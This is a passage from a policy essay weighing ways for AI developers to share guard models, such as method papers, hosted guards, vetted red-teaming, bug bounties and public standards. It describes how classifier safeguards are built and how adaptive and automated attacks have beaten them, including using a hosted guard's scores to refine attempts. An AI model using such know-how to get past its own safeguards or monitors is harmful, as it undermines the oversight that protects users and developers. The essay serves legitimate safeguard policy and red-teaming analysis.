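To show that a guard has become harder to beat, testers need new attacks designed against it. Old attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. A prompted Gemma 2 guard stopped the best existing attack on extremely harmful requests, but McKenzie and colleagues' own staged attack then beat it 71% of the time. Anthropic's classifiers had held up well against human testers before UK AISI's automated method got past them. A developer that retrains its guard on reported jailbreaks and then tests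 it on the same jailbreaks will learn very little about what the next attacker can do.

The clearest improvement so far is in Anthropic's classifiers, whose weights are secret. Anthropic has more money to spend on them than most developers who publish their safeguards' weights, and it can learn from attacks on its live service. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) had suggested that a system might gain security by studying the people who probe it and adapting to them. Those advantages make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from outside testing. But the testers didn't have the weights, so outsiders can test a safeguard rigorously without its developer publishing them.

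## Ways to share a safeguard without publishing all of it

The dispute in *Fortune* was about publishing a guard model's weights in full. A developer that decides not to publish them can still describe its method, run the guard for other companies, let selected people test it, publish a different model from the one it uses, or publish a standard for others to meet.

### Describing the method

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's current classifiers in enough detail for a skilled team to build something similar. The first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that reads the main model's internal activity as it writes a reply and estimates how harmful the exchange is. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic on to a separate classifier. The final score for those exchanges was

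score = 0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score)

and the system flagged 0.05% of requests overall.

A probe takes very little computation because it reuses the internal activity the main model has already produced. Anthropic's researchers calculate that a probe built for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations for each word or piece of a word. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or some 20,000 times as many. A company that runs an open-weight chat model on its own server could train a probe for it, given an engineer and enough labelled examples. If the homework company rents its main model from a large provider, it can't see the model's internal activity, so it can't use a probe.

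Attackers learn from the paper how the system's parts fit together and what kinds of attack beat the previous version, but they get no copy of the system to practise attacking. Anthropic can't take the paper back, but it can change the system the paper describes.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the weights of any of its classifiers or explained why not. The closest thing to a reason is in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which notes that the internal version contains proprietary information and "information that could enable threat actors". Those concerns explain why Anthropic cut parts of the report, and they may well apply to weights too. Anthropic also faces a commercial obstacle, because it made the second-stage classifier by retraining Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells. Publishing the classifier would give away a modified copy of that model. The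 probe would be useless without the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI had no such commercial obstacle, because it built gpt-oss-safeguard from models it had already published.

Anthropic has been more open about what its classifiers are supposed to block. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, it lists dozens of activities in four categories, from prohibited ones such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. OpenAI did roughly the reverse, publishing a model and keeping most of its own policies private. It released some policies for protecting teenagers, but says these "do not reflect the full extent" of its internal policies or safeguards.

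### Running the guard for other companies

A developer can keep a safeguard's weights on its own servers and let other companies send content to be checked. OpenAI does this with its Moderation API, which uses traditional classifiers with fixed policies. OpenAI also uses similar small, fast classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner, so other companies can use classifiers much like OpenAI's first-stage ones without having the weights.

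In some ways, hosting suits a small firm better than publication. The firm doesn't need a powerful chip, and it gets every fix as soon as the host makes it. The host can also log attempted attacks and close accounts. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries. The homework company, at 10,000 messages a week, would take more than a year to send that many. A host that knows what its customers normally send could notice such an attack early, unless the attacker spread it over many accounts.

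An attacker who signs up as a customer of a hosted guard can test it directly, without the main model's refusals getting in the way. If the service returns scores, the attacker can also see how close each attempt came to getting past the guard. The host therefore has to monitor its customers as well as their users.

Common Crawl, which publishes free web data, complained in a post on ROOST's launch that safety tools are often "closed off, expensive, or controlled by a few major players". All three complaints can apply to hosted guards, which also let the host read users' messages. The privacy objection is strong for a hospital that runs its own chat model so that patients' questions never leave the building. It is much weaker for a company that already sends every message to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the provider would see no new messages by running the guard too. Cost also depends on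 the company, since paying a host for a few thousand checks a week may well be cheaper than renting a chip to run gpt-oss-safeguard.

The host's control over the service is a harder objection to answer. The host can raise prices, change what the safeguard blocks or shut the service down, and it may be forced to do so. When the American government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost the model for nearly three weeks. A company that lost a hosted safeguard this way would have to run its chatbot without it or switch the chatbot off. This is the best argument for ROOST's view that a safeguard nobody can withdraw is a benefit.

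Control also lets a developer correct its mistakes quickly. Fable 5 came out with a very broad biology classifier, and Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to let more harmless requests through. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A developer that publishes a guard has less freedom to start with a rough version, because some companies will keep using that version for years.

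### Letting selected people test it

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the two government bodies early versions of its classifiers, models with and without safeguards, details of the system's design, lists of specific prohibited requests, and access to the classifiers' scores. Anthropic doesn't mention giving them the weights.

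The government testers found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack. Mavroudis hoped publication would lead to this kind of repair, but this one happened without it. In June 2026 Anthropic promised the American government early access to major new models and their safeguards. It also said it would share the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks so that others could test them independently.

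Anthropic also pays outsiders for jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for security flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Accepted applicants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers, and a set of harmful questions to try to make it answer.

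Anthropic's top reward was $15,000 in its earlier announcement and $26,000 by May 2025, when it estimated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. Its current classifiers have gone through more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. If the next hour had produced one, a $35,000 reward would have come to about $20 per hour of testing. Rewards have to rise much faster than this to keep attracting good testers as the safeguards improve.

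Reward programmes may not attract the best attackers. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak in an earlier two-stage version of the classifiers, but Anthropic's researchers report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did, after a lot of effort and with automated tools.

Participants also have to sign a confidentiality agreement. They can't reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even after the company has fixed it, and they can't discuss details of the classifiers. This keeps working attacks away from people who would copy them. But a developer whose safeguard has the same weakness may never hear about it, so much of the wider benefit of public research disappears.

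A developer could go further and give testers the weights, but each recipient might leak them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has an independent 2% chance of doing so in a year. With two recipients the chance of a leak is about 4%, and with 20 it is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

or one in three. A contract can require a tester to delete the weights, but it can't undo a leak. This option therefore works for a few government laboratories and not for thousands of small companies.

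Vetting tends to exclude small companies. FAR.AI offers the full version of its jailbreak report to governments, safety institutes, frontier developers and "established security researchers", and the homework company is none of these. Anthropic looks at an organisation's legitimacy and information security before letting it use Claude without the usual classifiers, and a three-person firm might struggle to document these. The checks could be lighter for less dangerous material, but applying would still take time, and a developer who would have spent an afternoon installing a free guard may not bother.

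### Publishing one guard and using another

OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard but kept Safety Reasoner, a more accurate related model, private. Attackers therefore have an exact copy of the safeguard that other developers use, but not of the one that protects ChatGPT.

Making the published model less like the private one protects the publisher but may leave adopters with a worse guard. A developer can limit this drawback by dividing subjects between the two models. The homework company mainly needs to stop bullying, sexual content and questions about drugs, so it loses little if the free guard has no special training on nerve agents. Successful attacks would do the most harm in subjects such as biological weapons, and a developer can keep its best classifiers for those subjects private. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without extra biological or cybersecurity data, which fits this approach,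 although OpenAI mentions that choice only in connection with people misusing the model as a chatbot. Biology companies would lose most from this division because they need a good guard for the subjects the published model leaves out.

This option doesn't protect the adopters themselves, since attackers can still practise on the guard that they run.

### Publishing standards and tests

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard lists common jailbreak techniques and requires that none of them, alone or combined, reliably gets a model to help with weapons capable of mass casualties or with cyberattacks. The standard doesn't include a guard model. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet it with defences that several companies already use and have described in public. They recommend filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and classifiers that read its internal activity, for which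 they cite Anthropic's paper. Publishing a method can therefore help even developers who never read the original paper.

A model that fails the standard has weaknesses that known engineering could have prevented, but passing doesn't guarantee security, because the standard's first version leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Passing may also take a long time. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested came from more than a year of repeated improvement.

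The standard doesn't include anything the homework company can install, but the company can use it to choose which main model to rent. Attackers can also use it to choose targets, because FAR.AI's leaderboard names the models that are cheapest to jailbreak. FAR.AI limited this risk by leaving details of successful jailbreaks out of the public report and sending the full version to the companies first.

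Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has divided a collection of tests in a similar way. Its AI security team, 0DIN, pays researchers for new attacks and turns the attacks into tests that companies can run on their own systems. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces the free release of the scanner that runs them, with 179 tests from the community and six from 0DIN's reward programme. Nearly 500 newer tests, covering attacks that aren't yet public, are available only in a paid edition.

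Mozilla argues that keeping its tools private would make 0DIN "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker". By its own figures, though, it released only about one in 80 of the tests from its reward programme, and it sells the rest. It says it will release more as the attacks become public. The delay gives developers time to fix a weakness before everyone can try it, but those who can't pay get no early warning. An attacker posing as a customer might get that warning, and Mozilla doesn't say in the announcement how it checks who is buying.

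### The options compared

| What the developer shares | What other developers gain | What an attacker can learn | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the guard it uses itself | The same guard, to run and modify | Almost everything except each company's own settings | No |
| The method only | A design, if they can build it | How the system works and what beat older versions | No, but it can change its own system |
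| A hosted guard | A working guard with immediate repairs | Verdicts and perhaps scores, while the host can log his attempts | Yes, at once |
| Access for vetted testers or governments | Little directly | Little, unless a tester leaks something | Yes for access, but not for leaked weights |
| A general guard, with the production version kept private | A working guard, probably a weaker one | Everything about the published guard and some clues about the private one | No for the published guard |
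| A standard or a set of tests | A target and a way to compare suppliers | Which services are weak, and some known attacks | It can issue a new version, but old copies remain |

A developer can move from a closed option to an open one later, but can't move back once the weights are out. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends that developers release advanced open-weight models in tiers, increasing openness only after they demonstrate safety. The paper covers general-purpose models, but its point about timing also applies to safeguards.

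The two invented cases from earlier show how waiting might help. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that publication would prevent 150 units of harm over two years, and a 30% chance that it would add 100. Publishing now would prevent a net 75 units on average. If the developer first ran a three-month trial that revealed which case was true, and published only if publication would prevent harm, the average would rise to about 92. Waiting is better as long as the trial takes less than about seven months. Real trials would leave some doubt, which reduces the benefit of waiting, but a hosted guard could provide some of the safeguard's benefit in the meantime.

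### Which premises still matter

With a hosted guard, attackers never get the weights, so it matters much less whether the weights would have helped them only a little (premise 2). It also matters less whether determined attackers succeed anyway (premise 1), because the developer no longer needs that claim to justify giving them a copy. Premise 4, that less determined attackers don't simply copy the methods of determined ones, also matters less, because the host can block a popular jailbreak for every customer at once. Only premise 3 matters as much as before, because the guard still has to stop people who would otherwise have got through.

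Publishing only the method also makes premises 1 and 2 less important, but far fewer developers benefit. Access for vetted testers doesn't depend on any of the four premises. It is meant to make premise 1 less true over time by finding jailbreaks before attackers do. A standard makes premise 1 less true for poorly defended services. It can also support premise 4, because a misuser refused by one service has fewer weak services to turn to, though he could still use an altered open-weight model. Publishing a general guard makes premise 2 less important for ChatGPT but leaves it just as important for the companies that install the guard.

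A hosted guard also reduces the benefit of publishing the weights. In the first invented case, publication stops 200 less determined people and adds 50 units of harm from determined attackers. If a hosted guard would have stopped 120 of those 200 anyway, publication prevents only 80 units of harm, which still outweighs the 50. If it would have stopped 160, publication prevents only 40 units and does net harm. The case for publishing the weights then depends on companies that can't use a hosted service, such as the hospital that keeps its patients' questions on its own servers.
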